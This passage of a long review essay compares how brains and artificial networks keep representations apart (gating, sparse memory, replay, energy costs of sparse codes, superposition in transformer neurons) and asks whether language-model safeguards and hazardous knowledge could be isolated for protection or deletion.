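Gating and stabilization together did far better than either alone. After 500 tasks, gating with SI averaged 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for SI alone. But some of the benefit came from knowing the task. When Masse and colleagues gave the network a task label without switching any units off, SI improved from 82.3% to 89.6% after 100 tasks. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) also concludes that gating is useful mainly when combined with stabilization, and adds that it is unclear whether brains use a similar principle.

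These are older results from small networks, and none of the experiments in the table involved a language model. Permuted MNIST also suits these methods because its tasks have sharp boundaries and share almost no pixel structure that separation could destroy. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) proposes gates that depend on the network's own activity instead of an outside task cue. It applies them to recall from an associative memory, so it does not test whether they would prevent forgetting during training.

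### Sparse distributed memory

Expansion and sparse firing can also protect old learning in artificial networks. Sparse distributed memory, a model that Pentti Kanerva developed in the 1980s, gives each neuron a fixed address in the space of possible inputs. The model stores a pattern in every neuron whose address is close to that pattern, and recalls it by reading from the neurons whose addresses are close to a cue. The number of neurons that two patterns share falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

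In 2023, Bricken and colleagues turned this into a layer for an artificial network, drawing on the cerebellum. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) reports the layer's results on Split CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object that a network learns two kinds at a time. The layer, which does not need a task label, forgot much less than an ordinary layer and did slightly worse than FlyModel, a network based on the fruit fly's smell circuit. Combining the layer with EWC gave the best result, although EWC needs to know when one task ends and the next begins.

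A layer that kept only its most active units, without the other features of sparse distributed memory, did poorly, so sparse firing alone did not prevent forgetting.

The test was also easier than training a whole network. The earlier layers, which turned photographs into features, were frozen, so the memory layer did not have to adjust to changes in those features.

### Replay in sleep and in training

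In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic interference by using two learning systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores new events quickly in well-separated patterns. The cortex learns slowly from many events, which lets it find what they have in common. The hippocampus later replays its memories to the cortex, so the cortex learns new things mixed with old ones.

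As a rat runs through a maze, its place cells fire in a sequence that matches its path, and they replay the sequence during later rest and sleep. *Recurrence of task-related electroencephalographic activity during post-training quiet rest and sleep* notes that the cortex replays activity at the same time, mostly in non-REM sleep (the stages without rapid eye movements) and soon after the animal falls asleep.

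But the cortex may start forming a memory at once and take time to make it usable, rather than simply receiving it from the hippocampus later. Kitamura and colleagues (2017) found that mice already had engram cells for a fear memory in the prefrontal cortex soon after learning. With support from the hippocampus, these cells matured over the following days and had more dendritic spines on day 12 than on day 2, while the hippocampal engram cells fell silent.

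Replay can itself cause interference, because the hippocampus reactivates old memories as well as new ones. Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 that sleeping mice replay the two at different times. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes distinct substates of non-REM sleep linked to slow changes in noradrenaline, a chemical that affects alertness. The researchers used pupil size to track these substates. The mice mostly replayed recent experiences when their pupils were small, and replayed older memories more often when their pupils were large. Disrupting the brief bursts of activity that accompany replay harmed recall of recent memories only if it was done while the pupils were small.

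This shows that the small-pupil periods matter for new memories, but not that separating the replay of old and new memories prevents interference. Testing that would require making both kinds of replay happen in the same substate and checking whether either memory was impaired. The finding is also compatible with complementary learning systems, since switching between old and new memories many times a night still mixes them.

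People may have a similar arrangement while awake. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from 25 people who practiced a sequence of movements with short rests. Replay happened more often when their pupils were smaller, and people with more replay improved more across the rests early in learning. The study looked only at newly learned movements, so it cannot show whether older memories are replayed at a different time.

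The counterpart in artificial networks is the kind of replay that stopped Marek and colleagues' small language model from forgetting its earlier tasks. It doesn't require a task label when the network is in use, or knowledge of which weights hold the old knowledge.

To protect a safeguard, a developer could therefore mix harmful requests with proper refusals into later training. This replay might preserve the behavior, but it would not keep the safeguard in separate units, directions or weights. For the same reason, replay does not help with containment, which requires hazardous knowledge to be stored where a developer can find and delete it.

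## What separation costs in energy, neurons and generalization

Every way of keeping representations apart has drawbacks. Sparse codes need many neurons, which use energy even while they are silent. Orthogonal codes need a separate direction for each representation, and a population has no more orthogonal directions than it has neurons. Separation also slows learning, because what an animal learns about one thing doesn't carry over to another if their representations have nothing in common. But sparse firing saves energy on signaling, so a brain might fire sparsely even if it gained nothing from separation.

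### The price of a spike

Neurons use most of their signaling energy, which is supplied by the molecule ATP, to pump out sodium that has flowed in. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up the energy use for rodents. Spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, used 47% of the energy, and the currents that spikes cause in receiving cells used 34%. Another 13% went to the resting potential, the voltage that a neuron maintains across its membrane even when silent. They predicted that brains would save energy by keeping no more than 15% of neurons active at once.

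Their budget overestimated the energy used by spikes because it relied on measurements from squid, whose giant nerve fiber lets in about four times as much sodium per spike as it needs. Cortical neurons in mammals let in only about 24% more than they need. With this lower figure, *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) attributes 21% of the cortex's signaling energy to spikes, 50% to the currents in receiving cells and 20% to resting potentials. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that older budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that carry chemical signals between cells. Spikes and the currents they cause still account for most of the signaling energy.

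Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used the 2001 figures to estimate how many neurons the human cortex can afford to have active at once. One spike costs about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, and just over half of that pays for currents in other cells. Resting potentials and the upkeep of cells take most of the cortex's energy. What remains, shared among 19 billion neurons, supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one spike every six seconds per neuron. Lennie counted ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. The share of neurons that can send one at any moment is then

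$$\frac{0.16}{50} \approx \frac{1}{312},$$

and this assumes that all the others are completely silent.

Lennie's estimate is rough, but the share of active neurons stays small under different assumptions. When Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the estimated energy per spike, the average rate rose only to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about one neuron in 53 to be active. The later correction for sodium has a smaller effect: it would lower the energy per spike by about a quarter, raising the average rate to roughly 0.22 spikes per second and the share of active neurons to about one in 230.

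One area can be much more active than average if others are less active. Lennie estimated that about 1.6% to 4% of neurons in the visual cortex are strongly active when people look at a flickering pattern, based on the extra glucose it uses. If 3% of neurons were active in each working area, less than a tenth of the cortex could work at once.

### How many neurons should fire

Activating more neurons at once takes more energy, but it also lets the population represent more things, so a tight energy budget alone doesn't determine how sparse a code should be. With 100 neurons, there are 100 possible patterns if one is active at a time, 161,700 if three are active, and about $10^{29}$ if 50 are active.

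Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, looked for the best compromise. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a large population is active, and that neurons are either on or off. The number of patterns then corresponds to

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per neuron. Let a silent neuron cost 1 unit of energy and an active one cost $k$ units more. The average cost per neuron is $1 + kp$, so the most efficient code maximizes $H(p)/(1+kp)$. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which requires

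$$(1+kp)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} = k\,H(p).$$

The terms containing $kp\log_2 p$ cancel, which leaves $(k+1)\log_2(1-p) = \log_2 p$, or

$$p = (1-p)^{k+1}.$$

The table lists solutions to this equation for several values of $k$, along with the energy needed to represent 100 bits. The unit of energy is the amount one silent neuron uses.

| Extra cost of an active neuron ($k$) | Best share active | Neurons needed | Energy used | Energy used if half are active |
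|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 32% | 111 | 181 | 200 |
| 10 | 16% | 160 | 410 | 600 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 476 | 2,055 | 5,100 |

When firing takes a lot of energy, a sparse code saves 60% of the energy but needs nearly five times as many neurons. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) explain in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* that the right choice depends on whether signals or cells use more energy. Using the estimates available at the time, they put the best share of active neurons between 1% and 16%.

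Lennie's figures put $k$ above 100, and *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* cites a range of 10 to 100. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, put $k$ between only 1.3 and 2.1, which makes it best for 30% to 40% of neurons to be active. One reason for their lower estimate is that they included the energy used to maintain ten glial cells (the brain's supporting cells) per neuron, whereas Lennie counted about one.

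A bigger reason is that they assumed an active neuron fires only three or four times a second. If it fired 50 times a second, as in Lennie's calculation, their energy figures would give a $k$ of about 26 even with ten glial cells per neuron, and the best share of neurons to have active would be about 9%. With one glial cell per neuron, it would be about 4%. So most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the firing rate assumed for an active neuron.

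Efficiency changes slowly around the optimum. At $k = 100$, a population with 1% of its neurons active still gets 83% of the maximum bits per unit of energy, and one with 10% active gets 88%. A brain could therefore make its codes somewhat sparser or denser for other reasons without wasting much energy.

The calculation also ignores noise and overlap between patterns. The energy savings alone could explain sparse firing in the brain, so sparse firing is weak evidence that evolution favored separation.

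Ordinary artificial networks usually don't save energy when units are silent, because their hardware multiplies by zero just as it multiplies by any other number. This makes $k$ close to zero and the best share 50%. Designs that skip inactive parts of a network can recover some of the savings, but otherwise engineers would need another reason to make features sparse.

### The cost of silent cells

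Expansion reduces spiking but adds cells to maintain. Together, these cells can use a lot of energy, as the cerebellum's granule cells show. Howarth and colleagues estimated that each granule cell uses only about a sixtieth as much energy as a Purkinje cell. But there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, so together they use 67% of the cerebellar cortex's signaling energy, compared with 15% for Purkinje cells.

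Granule cells use 71% of their signaling energy to maintain their resting potential and 10% on spikes. Maintaining that potential, which keeps the cells ready to fire, takes nearly half of all signaling energy in the cerebellar cortex. *Beyond synaptic plasticity*, a summary of a model of the cerebellum, describes signaling as needing less energy, because perhaps 1% of granule cells are active and their fibers are very thin. Sparse firing can reduce the energy used on spikes, but spikes already account for only a small share of the total.

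The estimate for the resting potential is uncertain, though, because it depends on how much current leaks through the granule cells' long, thin fibers, which nobody had measured well. If the fibers leaked as much as the cell bodies do, the cerebellar cortex would need 3.5 times as much energy as Howarth and colleagues calculated. That is far more than it uses, so the true leak must be smaller.

Neurons also use energy for processes other than signaling. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, note that only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to processing information. They blocked other processes one at a time in slices of young rats' brains and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats were among the processes that used the most energy, while making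 proteins used little. Even a neuron that never fires needs energy to maintain itself, though a growing brain may use more energy for construction than an adult brain does.

Across species, the number of neurons in a brain is a good predictor of its total energy use. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared three rodent and three primate species, including humans. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold, but glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. On average, an extra billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day.

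Glucose use per neuron varies widely between regions. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses roughly 20 times as much as one in the cerebellum, so expansion takes much less energy with small cells that have few connections. These figures include the cells' normal firing, so they don't show how much energy a silent cell uses. But they suggest that a brain can't add cells for separation without a matching increase in its food supply.

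### Coding when food is scarce

If memory and precise coding use a lot of energy, hungry animals might cut back on them. Plaçais and Preat reported in 2013 that starved fruit flies stop forming long-term memories of an odor paired with shocks. Slow rhythms in two pairs of dopamine neurons normally enable these memories, and the rhythms disappeared in starved flies. When the researchers artificially activated the neurons during training, the flies formed the memories again but died sooner. This is good evidence that forming long-term memories can shorten a hungry animal's life, but it does not show how much of that effect comes from keeping memories separate.

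A mouse experiment comes closer to measuring overlap. Padamsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons in the visual cortex of food-restricted mice reduced the currents at their synapses, which cut ATP use there by 29%. The neurons became easier to excite, so they fired about as often as before. But their responses became noisier, and each one responded to a 32% wider range of tilts. The mice also became worse at telling similar tilts apart.

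Broader tuning makes the population's patterns more alike. If each neuron's response follows a bell curve around its preferred tilt, two tilts whose patterns had a cosine of 0.5 before the restriction would have a cosine of about 0.67 after it. Giving the mice leptin, a hormone that normally reflects the body's fat reserves, restored their coding precision. The brain therefore seems to reduce precision in response to a signal that reserves are low, not because a lack of fuel directly prevents precise coding.

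Learning may also take a lot of energy. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) used a fluorescent sensor to track glucose inside neurons while mice learned a maze. In CA1, glucose fell most sharply on the first run and much less once the mice knew the way. When the researchers blocked the familiar route, the sharp fall returned, even though overall neural activity did not change significantly.

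Xue and colleagues suggest that some of the energy goes into changing the circuit. The energy the motor cortex used for a reaching movement normally fell over several days of practice, but it stayed high when a drug stopped the neurons from making new proteins. If learning uses so much energy, keeping tasks fully separate requires even more, because each new task must be learned in full, when an overlapping code could have shortened the learning.

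### Room for separate directions

The number of neurons also limits how many representations can be separate. A population of $N$ neurons has at most $N$ exactly orthogonal directions, and fewer in practice because the neurons' activity is correlated and their firing rates cannot fall below zero. The limit is lower still when each representation needs a subspace of several directions. Elsayed and colleagues described preparation and movement with ten directions each, and 127 neurons could hold at most 12 orthogonal subspaces of that size.

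Tolerating some overlap makes far more room. Take $M$ random patterns of +1s and −1s across $N$ neurons. The probability that two of them have a cosine larger than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so a set with every cosine within the limit must exist as long as

$$M \le e^{N\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For 1,000 neurons, the options compare as follows:

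| How separate the representations must be | How many fit |
|---|---|
| Each has 50 neurons to itself | 20 |
| Every pair is exactly orthogonal | 1,000 |
| Every cosine is between −0.2 and 0.2 | At least 22,000 |

The last number grows exponentially with the size of the population. With 10,000 neurons and the same tolerance, it is about $10^{43}$. But the population can use only a few of these directions at a time, because crosstalk from the active ones adds up. Giving each representation its own cells is by far the most wasteful option, but it is required if a representation is to be contained by deleting its cells.

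### What separate codes cannot share

The overlap that causes overwriting also lets learning spread. In the simple memory described earlier, the two inputs overlapped by 0.6. If both require the same answer, training on the first input alone brings the memory's output for the second 60% of the way to that answer. With orthogonal inputs, the memory would avoid overwriting but would have to learn the second answer from scratch.

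In 2025, Holton and colleagues showed the same trade-off in people and artificial networks. Both learned one task, then a second, and returned to the first. When the second task was similar to the first, they learned it faster but did worse on the first task afterwards. When the tasks were very different, the networks represented them separately, with less interference.

Some people gained more from the similarity but suffered more interference, while others avoided the interference but gained less. Networks behaved like the first group when their training encouraged overlapping representations, and like the second when it encouraged distinct ones.

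Sparseness affects this balance too, because a high threshold separates noisy versions of the same input as well as different inputs. In 2013, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analyzed networks with random connections and found that, in all the realistic cases they considered, the best compromise between telling inputs apart and generalizing came when each neuron responded to about 10% of inputs. This is denser than the 3.3% that is best for energy when $k$ is 100, but it would be nearly as efficient.

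### Codes that are partly shared

A brain does not have to choose between complete separation and complete overlap. Suppose a monkey sees one offer on the left and another on the right. Its neurons represent the left offer's value $v_L$ along a direction $a_L$ and the right offer's value $v_R$ along $a_R$, both of length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between them. The activity is $v_L a_L + v_R a_R$, and a readout along $a_L$ receives

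$$v_L + c\,v_R.$$

A moderate overlap between $a_L$ and $a_R$ gives a lot of transfer with a small loss of signal. If $c$ is 0.5, a readout trained only on left offers responds at half strength to a right offer shown alone, which is enough to rank right offers correctly without any training on them. When both offers are present, this readout also picks up half of the right offer's value. Another readout can avoid this interference completely by using only the part of $a_L$ that is orthogonal to $a_R$. It keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 87%, of the left signal. At a $c$ of 0.9 it would keep only 44%, so noise would do more harm.

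In 2024, Johnston and colleagues found this kind of code in five reward-related areas of monkeys' brains. The values of left and right offers were represented in different but not fully orthogonal subspaces, an arrangement they call semi-orthogonal. The codes were distinct enough to show which value belonged to which side, and similar enough to preserve information about value in general. When the monkeys chose badly, their neural activity was more likely to look as if the two values had been swapped between sides. This evidence linking the code to behavior is correlational.

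A population of neurons can also support generalization and fine distinctions at once if it has enough dimensions. In 2020, Bernardi and colleagues studied monkeys that responded to four pictures under two sets of rules, for a total of eight conditions. A decoder trained on some of the pictures to distinguish the two sets of rules could also distinguish them for the other pictures. Decoders for the expected reward and the correct action generalized in the same way. Because the activity patterns were not perfectly regular, other decoders could separate the eight conditions according to many arbitrary groupings.

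The human brain seems to use a similar compromise to track a person's own position and the positions of others. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 people who chased prey in a video game. The ten main directions for the player's own position captured 71% of the variation in the neurons' maps of that position, but only 12% of the variation in their maps of the prey's position. A decoder trained to read one position could still partly read the other.

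The maps may be less separate than they appear from these numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps of the player and the chased prey had a similarity of 0.13. Two maps of the same thing, estimated from different halves of the data, would have scored only about 0.22, so noise accounts for much of the apparent difference. The maps of the player and of prey that escaped had a similarity of 0.04, compared with the maximum of 0.21 that noise allowed. The brain may have shared more between the maps of the two positions that the player most needed to compare, the player's own and the chased prey's.

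Tasks can share one part of a code and keep another part separate. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* (2026), Tian, Zhao and colleagues taught three monkeys which of two buttons to press for each of two new pictures, then repeated this with other pictures. The monkeys' premotor cortex represented the decision in the same subspace each time. That subspace was nearly orthogonal to the one for the pictures, so new pictures barely disturbed the representation of the decision.

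The monkeys learned later pairs of pictures faster than the first pair. But when they had to swap the buttons for a pair they already knew, they learned more slowly than they had the first time. A shared code should have both effects, because it speeds up tasks that fit it and interferes with tasks that contradict it. The tasks always came in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up, though that would not explain why the final, swapped task was the slowest.

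Sharing is also safe when a brain never needs two signals at the same time. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025), mice heard two tones a second apart and, after another pause, had to lick if the tones matched. They had to remember a tone during the first pause and whether to lick during the second. The medial prefrontal cortex used overlapping subspaces for these two memories, and the mice performed better when the subspaces overlapped more.

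This result is consistent with the idea that orthogonal codes protect memory, because the mice no longer needed the first tone once they had compared it with the second. The two memories occupied the same subspace at different times, so they could not interfere. A memory does need protection when it has to last while new sounds arrive, as in Libby and Buschman's experiment. Osako and colleagues found no link between overlap and performance in the parietal cortex, so sharing a subspace may not help in every brain region.

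The best balance may also change as an animal learns. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung that uses four properties of a code's geometry to predict how well it will generalize. With few examples, the best code is compressed into a few dimensions and keeps only the most informative features. With more experience, the best code uses more dimensions and represents different features along independent directions. The researchers found this shift in artificial networks and in recordings from rats. The finding suggests that separation does the most harm to generalization early in learning, when an animal has too little data to learn each feature on its own.

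### When saving energy separates codes

Energy limits can also produce separation. In 2023, Whittington and colleagues proved that two constraints can push each neuron in a simple network to represent a single variable. Firing rates can't fall below zero, and an energy penalty applies to activity and strong connections. Their proof covered statistically independent variables. In 2025, Dorrell and colleagues worked out more general conditions, which depend on the range of combinations that occur, and especially on whether the variables reach their extremes together. Under these conditions, the variables don't have to be independent.

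An example shows why. Two neurons have to represent two variables, $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1. With separate neurons, the first fires at $x + 1$ and the second at $y + 1$, because each needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative rates. With mixed neurons, the first fires at $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second at $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, each plus a baseline. The variables are equally easy to read out in both schemes. Energy use is the average squared firing rate, summed over both neurons.

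| Combinations of $x$ and $y$ that occur equally often | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both at an extreme: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| Only one at an extreme: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, $x + y$ can be as low as −2, so a mixed neuron needs a baseline of about 1.4. In the second row, $x + y$ never falls below −1, so a baseline of about 0.7 is enough. The variables are uncorrelated in both rows, so correlation does not explain the difference. Both totals in the first row would stay the same even if $x$ and $y$ were correlated, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occurring more often than the other two combinations.

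In this theory, separate and mixed neurons both represent $x$ and $y$ along orthogonal directions. Energy determines only whether each variable also has its own neurons, which makes the theory relevant to containment.

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed several of the theory's predictions in more complex artificial networks. They also used it to explain why some recordings from the entorhinal cortex found separate cells for location and reward while others found cells that mixed the two. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the recordings. A stronger test would be to change which combinations of location and reward an animal experiences and check whether its cells mix the two more or less than before.

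The theory suggests that engineers could penalize activity and choose training data in which the variables occur in all combinations. For example, a developer who wants harmfulness to have its own units might include both harmful and harmless requests on every topic. But the proofs assume enough neurons for every variable to have its own, and a language model that represents more features than it has units cannot meet that condition.

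## How far artificial networks keep features apart

Language models probably represent more features than they have units, at least in some parts. For several years, most interpretability researchers assumed that single neurons therefore mixed too many features to mean much. Work from 2026 challenges that assumption for some parts of the network but not for others.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each one, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

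$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. The attention block adds $a^{(i)}$, which carries information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds $m^{(i)}$, which it computes separately for each token.

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron combines the residual stream with its input weights and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. In many recent models the activation can be negative, in which case the neuron adds a vector pointing in the opposite direction.

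MLP neurons are natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a feature can have its own neuron. In the residual stream, a feature can only have its own direction. The stream has no natural units, because you could rotate it and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing how the model behaves.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the classic demonstration of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Errors on some features counted more toward the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

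When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and non-neighboring ones are 144° apart, so their overlaps are 0.31 and −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can remove the false signals by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and turning anything negative into zero. This weakens the true signal to 0.69, but larger weights can restore it.

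The same threshold can fail when two features are active:

| Active features | Reading for 1 | For 2 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbors) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbors) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of inputs have two or more active features. If each is active 1% of the time, that share falls to 0.1%. Superposition therefore works best for rare features.

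The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than other rare features. Ordinary training won't necessarily provide them. In the toy network, a feature got its own direction if it was important for reducing the loss, but a sign of danger that appears in one document in a million has little effect on the average loss.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

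A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* tries to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, since people often confuse the two. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two features along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) make both neurons polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. A rotation would give each feature its own neuron, but no rotation could do that for five features in two dimensions.

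If an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The dispute over neurons

Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In late 2026, several groups argued for going back to neurons.

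The boldest claim came in October from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. The paper reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In roughly 90% of cases, a neuron's activations of a given sign had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

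These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be left out. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could count as having one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figures as a rough guide.

Cammarata's other evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied well-known examples of polysemantic neurons. After changes to its architecture, but not its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

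This is encouraging for understanding a network, but less so for isolating its features. If related features are the ones that share neurons, then knowledge of how to treat poisoning might share neurons with knowledge of how to poison someone. A developer would most want to separate features like these.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP is divided into many smaller ones (experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though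 using random text for comparison made the task easier.

Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows program looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if you consider only its inputs, but it makes the same contribution in both cases.

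Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure would exclude a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because it never adds both at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In those cases, a developer cannot remove the fact by deleting one or two neurons, even if every neuron involved is easy to interpret.

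Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", not "the parents is"). When they left about 200 MLP neurons unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activations, the model's preference for the correct verb stayed almost intact. When they fixed only those 200 instead, the preference almost disappeared. These neurons are therefore nearly sufficient for the task and necessary for it, but they might also be essential for other tasks.

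### More neurons, but a smaller share

The main reply to Goodfire so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026). It measured how many neurons each model had to keep active on each token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%, the limit Goodfire used. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In the other three families of ordinary models, the share also fell with size, while the number grew by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

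Overlap between tokens depends more on the share of a model's neurons that each token uses than on the number. If two unrelated tokens used random sets of neurons, the second would use 37.9% of the first token's neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. By this measure, larger models separate unrelated tokens better, even though each token uses more neurons. However, larger models are harder for people to understand because there are more neurons to follow for each token.

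The study also found that Goodfire's result looks less sparse when the count includes a shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all of the shared expert, which brings the total to about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

All these shares are larger than the 5–10% of a fruit fly's Kenyon cells that respond to an odor. The comparison is loose because a neuron in a language model counts here if the model's predictions depend on it, while a Kenyon cell counts if it responds at all.

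*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another pseudonymous post, asks which texts Goodfire's results come from and whether they would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters for safeguards because attackers deliberately write unusual prompts. A neuron that responds to only one thing in ordinary text might respond to something else in an attack.

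### Superposition in the residual stream

MLP neurons could be mostly free of superposition even if it is common elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more because every layer's features have to pass through it. Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors caused by superposition would probably not be worthwhile.

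If this is right, a safeguard might have its own neurons but still share the residual stream with thousands of other features. When one component writes to the stream and another reads from it, their directions may overlap by accident. The overlap connects the two components, even if the connection is useless or harmful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study these connections, which they call interference weights, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

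In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections between pairs of features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Such a connection causes no crosstalk on ordinary text, but it could if unusual prompts or further training made both features active at once.

### Why clean neurons might not stay clean

The studies of neuron activity described so far measured models with fixed weights, so they provide evidence about crosstalk but not overwriting. Training can change a neuron's weights whenever its activation affects the loss, regardless of the neuron's current function, so a neuron with one function can gain another or lose the original.

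Using few neurons per token gives little protection over a whole training run. Suppose each token uses a random 21.5% of the neurons, as in the largest Gemma 3 model. The share of neurons that 20 tokens would all leave unused is

$$(1 - 0.215)^{20} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Real tokens are not random, so a narrow dataset would leave more neurons unused. But fine-tuning usually involves many thousands of tokens, and weak activations can produce updates too.

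A model can also lose a rarely used ability with only a small rise in average loss. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, for example, a model could stop recognizing such requests with almost no effect on its average loss. Goodfire's ablation test shows that weak activations matter little for most text, but it can't rule out that a safeguard depends on them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired during the original training. New behavior may therefore depend on many of the same neurons as old behavior, which would leave the network less to learn but make the two behaviors less separate.

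A direct test of isolation would fine-tune a model on unrelated data, measure how much each existing feature changed, and check whether features with their own neurons changed less than features that share neurons. It would have to compare features that are equally common and important, because rare features might change more for other reasons.

### Separate subspaces in mixed neurons

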